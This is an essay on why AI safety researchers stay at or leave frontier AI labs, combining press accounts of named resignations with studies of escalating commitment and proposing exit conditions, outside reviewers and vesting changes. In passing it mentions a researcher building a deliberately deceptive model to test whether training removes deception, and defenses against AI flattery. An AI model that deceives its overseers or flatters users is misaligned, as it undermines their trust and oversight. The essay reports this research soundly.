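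Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. Someone concerned only with money would probably have waited two more months. He did own shares in OpenAI, so quitting cost him less of his wealth than it would have cost a colleague whose only shares were unvested. His case shows that unvested equity doesn't always keep people from leaving, but it can't show how many others stay because of it.

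How escalation applies to Coxon's choice depends on what we count as his investment. His four months at Anthropic were a small investment, which should have made leaving easy. His three years of pretraining work were a larger one, and Hindustan Times reports that a friend had tried to talk him out of that work because it could be dangerous for the world. He continued, and said he had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary. That was a reasonable ground for continuing if the assumption was well founded. An observer can't tell whether he left as soon as the evidence turned against it or some time afterwards.

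He also did not accuse Anthropic of ignoring its safety staff. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, though he worried that racing would force it to. Reporter.gr, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* interview, adds that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He then concluded that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. As for the influence premise, safety staff might well shape what Anthropic does, but he no longer thought one company's good conduct was enough.

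Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In a later post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, he said the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

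Hubinger had been at the company since at least July 2023, when Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that he was building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception.

That project affects how we read his reply. A researcher who joined to study dangerous behavior in advanced models can take the lack of a plan as a reason to keep working on one, while for someone who joined to make the company slow down, it would be evidence of failure. Stanciuc interprets the reply as the decision of someone who finds the case for continuing good enough, but the quoted posts don't give Hubinger's reasons for staying.

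Schultze's students tended to judge evidence about their own choice more favorably than other people did. Hubinger made a public assessment that was unfavorable to his employer while he still worked there. This means a person can stay without claiming that things are going well, though it doesn't prove that Hubinger weighs the evidence correctly or that he would leave if it got worse.

Other employees seem to have agreed with much of what Coxon said. The Irish Times quotes an Anthropic worker who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Its report draws on interviews with a dozen employees across the companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. If those accounts are typical, the people who left and the people who stayed differ less about the danger than about where they can do something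 about it. Staff who stay to press for a pause are still testing the influence premise, and they could reasonably wait to see whether the executives listen.

### Leaving an employer and leaving a strategy

Someone can be committed to a company, to the strategy of working inside frontier AI companies, or to both. Friends, a team and unvested shares tie a person to an employer. Someone who has spent years telling others that change has to come from the inside becomes tied to the strategy, and can stay committed to it after changing jobs.

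| Person | Employer | Work inside frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Stayed at Anthropic | Continued |
| Jan Leike | Left OpenAI for Anthropic | Continued |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | Stopped |
| Mrinank Sharma | Left Anthropic | Stopped |
| Jacob Coxon | Left OpenAI for Anthropic, then left Anthropic | Continued after the first move, stopped after the second |

Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and says he thought the company was investing too little in controlling future systems. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same line of research. He gave up on his employer soon after his team's position became untenable, but he kept backing the same strategy.

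Leike's move from OpenAI to another company was sensible if OpenAI was the problem. He could have learned a great deal about OpenAI's priorities without learning much about whether safety research can work elsewhere. But people can also blame an employer to avoid asking whether their strategy failed, and their job history would look the same in either case.

A rough calculation shows how much one bad employer should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that safety staff can have real influence at *some* frontier companies, and a 30% chance that they can't at any. If some companies do allow it, the researcher thinks any particular company has a 60% chance of being one of them. Before taking a job, the researcher should put the chance of having real influence there at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

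After one company turns out badly, the chance that the strategy can work anywhere falls from 70% to about 48%. The chance of influence at the next company falls to 29%, and to 16% after a second failure. A researcher who blames each employer and learns nothing about the strategy would still put the chance of influence at 42% for each new company. Specific knowledge about the next company, such as who runs it and how it has treated its safety teams, could justify a higher number, but the researcher should be able to say what that knowledge is.

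Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment, left OpenAI after losing trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems, according to NDTV. He then started a research team that forecasts how AI might develop. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from speaking about his concerns. If others signed such agreements, the public record is missing some of their reasons for leaving, perhaps including those of the people who were angriest.

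Sharma's departure is harder to classify. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, and in February 2026 he published the letter he had sent to colleagues. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presents it as a sign that the company had drifted from its founding principles. But in the sentence it quotes, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, not only at Anthropic but also in himself and in society. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found the letter painfully short of specifics and noted that Sharma hoped to study poetry.

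According to Haber.ba's *Svijet je u opasnosti*, Sharma also wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He was proud of his work against bioterrorism and of defenses against AI flattery that had gone into production systems. Those defenses are evidence that safety staff can change a company's products. Someone who leaves after achieving their goals hasn't abandoned a failing course of action, so his resignation may not count as giving up on influence.

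### When the reasons change

The clearest public description of a changing rationale concerns Anthropic as a company. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about two years later, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

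In his view, each step followed from the belief that Anthropic was more likely to do good than its competitors. If that is true, falling behind is a harm, so people can justify compromises that keep the company ahead. This resembles the pattern that escalation predicts, in which the reason changes while the course continues. But a company could also have learned that safety research needs the best models, or that rivals weren't going to wait. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether new facts ever led the company to slow down to its own disadvantage. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, says that Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying the pretraining of its next model and bringing in outside evaluators, so by this account they did.

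According to DoNews, Zarkesh also says Anthropic staff tended to read a rival's safety measures as tactics. For instance, when OpenAI voluntarily released data about a pretraining run, they reportedly found it easier to see the release as a competitive move than as an honest attempt at cooperation. Someone could test this claim of bias by asking staff to judge the same action under different company names.

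Zarkesh says he was surprised by how much his perspective shifted during three months away. He had hundreds of conversations in that time with journalists, people in AI safety and people at other companies. Those conversations may have corrected a view he had picked up from his colleagues. But by then he also had a resignation to explain, and people outside Anthropic are more likely to agree with it.

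Joe Carlsmith's reasons are more useful for tracking change because he wrote them down before he joined Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He wasn't confident that this was the best way for him to help, but he thought it was possible and worth testing.

He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them build it yet. He still thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance because, like Karnofsky, he believed a frontier company could do useful things that others mostly couldn't. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do them if they would seriously hurt its business.

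Carlsmith also argued that safety-minded people can be right to work at a company that does harm overall if their own work there does enough good. He named Hubinger as one such person at Anthropic. This argument makes Carlsmith's own choice depend less on the company's behavior. If Anthropic weakens a commitment, that reflects badly on Anthropic but not necessarily on the value of designing Claude's character. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means fewer events can count as negative feedback on his decision.

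He did name some reasons he might leave. He would see it as a strong reason if the job kept him from writing publicly as he wanted to, but he thought he was most likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He wrote that if joining proved a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up, and to leave." Before his first day, he also said that other work at Anthropic might interest him if this role didn't suit him. An observer who didn't know this might take a later change of teams as a new excuse for staying.

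A reader pressed him on taking equity, and he replied that he would accept it for now and keep the question open. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said that equity had almost no effect on their judgment. The employee thought their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know influenced them much more. As another reader objected, people aren't reliable judges of their own motives, but the list still points to reasons someone might stay in a job besides money and escalation.

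### Who is missing from the record

These are a handful of people, most of whom became known because they resigned or answered someone who had. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A researcher who left the same week to spend more time with her children would not appear in these articles. Alberto says many others have quit for Coxon's reasons without attention because the press prefers stories about people who move between companies. If he is right, the public cases also understate how many people abandon the strategy altogether.

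The available retention figures cover all employees and don't separate out safety staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research published in May 2025 by the investment firm SignalFire on people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. High retention could come from warranted persistence, escalation, good pay or pleasant colleagues.

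The departure of the most doubtful staff could badly distort a survey. If 100 safety researchers give the influence premise a 50% chance on average, and bad news lowers everyone's estimate by 10 points, the average falls to 40%. If the 20 most doubtful people then leave, and their average is 15%, the average among those who remain is about 46%. If instead the 33 most doubtful leave, and their average is 20%, the remaining average is almost exactly 50%. Surveys before and after would then find almost the same average, although everyone had become more doubtful.

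Anthropic's public share offering may soon provide evidence about how far money keeps staff at the company. The Week reports that the offering, in November 2026, made nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees millionaires. People who stayed mainly for their shares should leave in larger numbers once they can sell. Those who remain may then express more faith in the strategy. This could happen because the doubters have left, or because those who stay can no longer cite money as their reason and, like Staw's cadets, come to value the work more. A rise in average enthusiasm would fit either explanation.

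### A study that could separate the explanations

The necessary study would begin before anyone had a job to defend. Researchers would recruit people with offers from frontier AI companies, including those who turn the offers down, and ask each of them a few questions:

1. How likely is it that safety staff will get the company to delay a major release within two years?
2. What would change your mind, and at what probability would you leave?
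3. What is your best alternative, and how does it compare?
4. Whom have you told about your decision, and how many unvested shares do you hold?

The researchers would match people who accepted with people with similar skills and opinions who declined. Every six months they would ask both groups for their forecasts again and have them judge the same events. They would have to keep following people who leave, or selective departure would bias the results.

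Staff know things that outsiders don't, so a well-informed employee may have good reason to discount a frightening headline about a real event. Some of the events should therefore be short invented cases that include all the relevant information, with the company's name assigned at random. Staff might, for example, judge a cut to a safety team's computing budget less harshly when their own employer makes it than when a rival does. External evaluators working inside a company would be a valuable extra group for the real events, since they see confidential information but didn't choose the company's strategy.

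The analysis should compare changes in the odds that staff and outsiders give, so that staff who merely started out more hopeful don't look stubborn. If staff opinions change around the dates when shares vest, money is a likely cause. If individuals' confidence falls while the average among current employees stays steady, that would suggest that people who lose confidence are leaving.

Escalation would produce a more specific pattern. Some people would stay after their forecasts fell below the level at which they had said they would leave, even though their alternatives were as good as before. Their reasons for staying wouldn't be on their original list, and outsiders with the same information wouldn't find those reasons convincing. The pattern should also be weaker in people who joined through an acquisition.

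Smaller surveys of AI company staff already circulate. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* mentions one in which 58% of Anthropic staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, though that question was about the technology rather than their influence. Recruiting enough safety staff would be harder. A study with one question would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly the responsibility effect after bad results in the 2025 replication. If each person judged ten events and their answers were moderately correlated (0.3), about 65 per group would be enough. Even Superalignment was too small to supply that many people, so several companies would have to take part, and their employees would have to trust that no manager would ever see the answers.

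## Measures that make it easier to change course

A safety researcher can guard against escalation without knowing whether she is escalating. Psychologists have tested several ways of getting people to drop failing projects, and some would take her little effort. The most promising is a stopping rule that a well-informed outsider sets in advance. Reassuring people after a failure can backfire, and a new person in charge may persist as stubbornly as the old one.

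### Targets and judgments of process

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques for making people respond to evidence about a losing course of action. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if results fell short, and judging people by how they reached a decision rather than by how it turned out.

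These techniques address different causes of persistence. When people have less to fear from failure, they feel less need to justify their earlier choices. A target makes ambiguous results easier to interpret, which fits the earlier finding that people who had a standard for judging results increased marketing spending less after bad news. Judging how managers make decisions gives them less reason to gamble on a failing project, because a manager judged only on results can save her reputation only if the project recovers. With this approach, the head of a safety team would ask whether a researcher's advice was sound given the evidence at the time, whether or not the company followed it.

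The finding about process accountability has not held up. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not get the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the treatment. FORRT's record for *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as a failure. The replication concerned only how people expect others to judge them, so it isn't direct evidence against minimum targets.

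Boulding (1997) found that managers deciding what to do about a new product that was doing badly distorted new information to make the launch look more successful than it was. Committing in advance to their own stopping rule did little to help, contrary to Simonson and Staw's finding. A rule from an informed outside source reduced both the distortion and the tendency to continue.

Boulding's explanation is that managers find it hard to write an accurate rule for a complex situation. They may also have learned something from the outside rule about what results a good product should produce. If so, they followed it because it was informative, not because they had promised to. An outside rule could help a safety researcher in either way. Someone who has worked at several AI companies may know how often managers reject safety advice even at a company that takes it seriously, which a new recruit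 probably doesn't know.

New recruits may also doubt that they need a rule. In the three experiments in *Before Escalation* (2008), people underestimated how much they would escalate and overestimated how much they would regret it. So a recruit who is sure she would leave if the job wasn't working is probably overconfident, and she can't count on regret to make her leave later.

### Reassurance and self-worth

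In articles for managers, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to tell a competent manager that her failed decision had been a good one at the time. They thought this would make it easier for her to stop backing it. They also advised giving later decisions to someone else. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested both recommendations on 123 employees of an international engineering firm.

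The employees imagined running one of the firm's divisions. The division had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a $1 million sale, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the last $40,000 gave a 20% chance of recovering all the money spent. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, while stopping would lose $60,000. Half of the employees read that they had approved the original spending, and half read that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the approval as either good judgment or poor judgment that people might regard as a disaster. The table shows how many chose to continue.

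| Who approved the spending | After "good judgment" | After "poor judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Reassurance had the opposite of the intended effect. Among people who had approved the spending, those who read that they had shown good judgment continued more than twice as often as those who read that they had shown poor judgment. Among people who had inherited the decision, the feedback made no reliable difference. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of those who had approved the spending continued, compared with 45% of those who had inherited the decision. Changing the decision-maker therefore helped very little on average, and mainly after reassurance.

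Barton and colleagues conclude that companies should keep the original managers and describe disappointing results in negative terms, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Participants who read about a disaster may have concluded that the sale was hopeless, whatever odds the scenario gave. The two versions also worded the final choice differently. Reassured participants could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while criticized participants had to "accept a loss" of $60,000.

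Everyone in the study also received accurate figures. In a real company, people who expect blame tend to hide bad news, which is why Staw and Ross urged companies to reward honest reporting. A safety team that scolds its members for failed projects will hear about the failures late, even if it then stops the projects promptly.

Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues (2008) found in *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* that the kind of reassurance matters. They studied self-affirmation, which means restoring one's sense of worth by turning to something one values. Students picked a division in Staw's two-division case and learned that it had done badly. Some then answered questions about the value they had ranked as most important, such as religion or art, while others answered questions about the value they had ranked last.

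Those who reflected on their most important value put $8.58 million of the $20 million back into the failing division, compared with $12.55 million in the other group (*d* = 0.94). Students who had inherited the choice put in $10.20 million. With only about 20 students in each group, the $3.97 million difference has a margin of error of about $2.8 million, so the true effect could be much smaller.

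In another experiment, 84 students chose which of two candidates to hire as a trader, and the person they hired performed poorly. Some then learned that a test had put them in the top 10% of their university for creativity, and others learned the same about their decision-making. Compared with students who received no praise, those praised for creativity committed less time and support to the trader (*d* = 0.56), and those praised for decision-making committed more (*d* = 0.65).

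Sivanathan's team thinks that praise for the ability in question draws attention to the standard a person has just failed to meet, which increases the need for self-justification. A simpler explanation is that people told they are excellent at making decisions have some reason to think better of the candidate they picked. That could also explain why Barton's reassured managers continued. It doesn't explain why praise for creativity reduced commitment, so the threat to self-worth may still play a part.

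After a company overrules a safety researcher, her manager should be careful about telling her that she has superb judgment and was right to join. This may be true, but it could make her decision to join harder to reconsider. Spending ten minutes on something else she values before deciding whether to stay takes so little effort that even weak evidence justifies it. She should choose that value with some care, because the one most important to many safety staff, protecting people from dangerous AI, is also the one that led them to the job.

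### Changing the decision-maker

A safety team could ask someone who didn't choose a research program to decide whether to continue it, and a company could do the same with its strategy. The case for this depends on the responsibility effect, which recent replications have only partly supported. The measure also wouldn't work for a researcher's decision about her own career, which nobody else can make for her.

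In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments to test whether replacing the decision-maker reduces escalation. In its record for Staw's original study, FORRT lists their result as mixed and reports that the first experiment found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. A new decision-maker may therefore help less as decisions accumulate. One plausible reason is that a successor who approves the next payment then has their own choice to defend.

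Experiments on preference by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that a successor who already liked the option may also persist with it from the start. A company that picks a successor because he shares his predecessor's vision could therefore replace its leader without becoming any more likely to change course.

Feeling close to a predecessor can also make people commit more to that person's choices. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), 55 students read that an earlier participant had funded a division that then did badly. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings when he made the decision invested more in the division than those who had tried to stay objective (*d* = 0.58). In a study of 54 other students, a similar exercise made participants more generous to an employee someone else had hired (*d* = 0.59).

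The third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known to ignore sunk costs. Those who first wrote about a time they had worked with other people invested more in the earlier participant's failing choice than those who wrote about working alone (*d* = 0.96), although they had learned nothing about him. An effect that large from a short writing task in such a small sample is probably an overestimate. The second experiment measured commitment by the pay raise and extra vacation that students gave the struggling employee, so its result may also have another explanation: imagining someone else's day may have put them in a kinder mood.

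Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders. When the head of a safety team leaves, it is easy to promote a colleague who helped design the team's program and is close to the people who run it. That colleague knows the work best, which is a good reason to put them in charge of it, but someone else should decide whether the program continues.

### When leaving is the act

People often prefer to leave things as they are, so researchers might tend to stay in their jobs by default. After bad news, however, people may prefer to make a change.

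In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) ran four experiments with 776 participants, adapting Arkes and Blumer's story about a plane that radar can't detect. In one version, the project would close unless the participant took action to release more money. In the other, it would continue unless the participant took action to stop it. Participants were more willing to continue when continuing required action (*d* = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). In the third experiment, their willingness averaged 50 out of 100 when continuing required action and 39 when stopping did. Feldman and Wong suggest that bad results make people want to do something, so they favor whichever option feels like doing something.

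If this carries over to jobs, people should find it slightly easier to leave after bad news because leaving requires action. Most people already seem to think of stopping a project as the action. When the story didn't say which option was the action, 78% of participants in one experiment and 65% in another thought the project would continue if they did nothing.

All four experiments used the same story, and the two versions differed in more than wording. In the version where the project continued by default, the company had already set aside the whole budget. That should have made continuing more attractive, if anything, so it probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that every participant had to make a decision, while an employee can go for years without having to make one. A researcher who feels the urge to act after a setback can also satisfy it without resigning, by writing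 a longer memo, moving to another team or starting a new project, all of which extend her commitment.

The result also complicates the advice to resign every year unless one actively decides to stay. That rule would force a researcher to decide, but it would make staying the option that requires action. A yearly review might work better if staying and leaving both required an action, such as committing to another year or applying for three jobs elsewhere.

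### Exit conditions

An exit condition describes what would make someone leave a company, and they write it before they join. It applies Simonson and Staw's minimum targets to a career. "I'll leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague, because almost any company can point to something it does for safety. A more useful condition might be "I'll leave if managers haven't delayed or changed at least one release on the safety team's advice by the end of 2028", with a named outsider judging whether they have.

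Joe Carlsmith has said he might leave Anthropic if the job restricted his public writing, which comes close to setting a condition for leaving in advance. He would notice such a restriction quickly, and readers might too. But the condition concerns his own freedom to write, and it is much harder to specify how much influence would justify staying.

People can reinterpret a condition when the time comes to act on it. A researcher whose deadline passes without a delayed release might decide that a small change to a safety report counts, or that the team would have won if one executive hadn't been on leave. Organizations face the same temptation, and Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause when it no longer thought the pledge made sense. Changing a condition is sometimes justified, because people learn things after they join that they couldn't have known before. To make excuses harder,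 a researcher could give the outsider a veto over changes, or decide in advance that any change takes effect only after six months, so that a change made in March wouldn't affect an April deadline.

A rigid rule can also force out someone whose influence is about to matter. The table applies several rules to the researcher in the earlier worked example over four periods. In each period, the company weakens a safety commitment with a probability of 0.3 if the influence premise is true and 0.7 if it is false. The last column gives the average loss from her mistakes, using the same payoffs as before: a loss of 8 for leaving wrongly and 4 for staying wrongly.

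| Rule | Leaves although the premise is true | Stays although the premise is false | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 0% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Leave after two weakened commitments | 35% | 8% | 1.8 |
| Leave after three | 8% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Leave after four | 1% | 76% | 1.3 |

In this example, a rule of leaving after two weakened commitments is worse than having no rule, because it ignores the periods in which nothing bad happened, which are evidence in the company's favor. Two quiet periods exactly offset two bad ones, leaving the probability at its original 0.6. Few people would notice this while writing a list of conditions before their first day, which supports Boulding's explanation of why managers' own rules didn't help them. With different probabilities, a different rule would be best, so a researcher should try several sets of plausible numbers before choosing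 a rule.

She can also make the condition trigger a review instead of a resignation. Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, suggests something similar for situations that may change unpredictably, where it is hard to plan a specific action but people can still plan to think carefully when the moment comes. After two weakened commitments, the researcher would have to set aside a weekend, update her estimates and compare her job with the alternatives. She could then stay if her team was about to win an important argument. This protects her from quitting too early, but it gives bias another chance to influence the decision, so she shouldn't conduct the review alone.

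### Outside review

McNamara (2002) describes a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis in which closer monitoring reduced escalation. Daly and Sætre (2023) list research-based ways to end projects, including third-party assessments and making people accountable before they decide. The timing probably matters. A researcher who knows in advance that she will have to explain her reasoning has a motive to consider both sides, but if someone challenges her only after she has announced that she is staying, she has a motive to defend herself.

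The reviewer shouldn't be a close colleague, because Gunia's team found that people who feel connected to a decision-maker tend to escalate commitment to that person's choices. A prominent critic of AI companies is also a poor choice, since critics can have past decisions to defend. Two reviewers who disagree about the influence premise would be better than one. If both think the researcher's reasons for staying have become weaker, she should take that seriously.

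Confidentiality is the main practical obstacle. The researcher may be unable to describe a rejected recommendation or an unreleased model, and if she chooses what to reveal, the reviewers will see the evidence as she sees it. The reviewers could partly solve this by writing a short list of yes-or-no questions before she joins, such as whether managers have delayed any release on her team's advice. They could ask the same questions every six months, if her employer allows her to answer. Her answers would reveal little about any particular model, and she would find it hard to make a "no" sound better than it is.

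Whole teams could get an outside evaluation more easily than individual employees could, because a company can give the evaluator access to confidential records. The evaluator would need to see the team's original targets as well as its latest results. Otherwise the team could replace a target it had missed with one it had already met.

### Lowering the cost of leaving

Money can make leaving less threatening without anyone having to tell staff that their judgment was good, so it shouldn't backfire the way Barton's reassurance did. The simplest arrangement is savings. A researcher who can live for a year without a salary can resign before finding another job, and can turn down an offer from another AI company she would otherwise have had to accept. Keeping in touch with possible employers also helps, because it makes a good outside offer more likely.

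Companies could vest equity monthly instead of yearly. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 in shares a year and decides in June that she should leave. If the shares vest once a year in December, resigning immediately costs her all $500,000, including the half she has already worked for. If they vest monthly, she keeps $250,000 and gives up only what she would have earned by staying. Monthly vesting removes the temptation to wait for a particular date, though the remaining money still gives her a reason to stay.

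An employer might resist changing its vesting schedule, because yearly vesting helps it keep staff. In that case, a researcher could hold her yearly review just after her shares vest, when leaving costs her the least. If she still wants to stay, she can be a little more confident that she isn't only waiting for the next payment.
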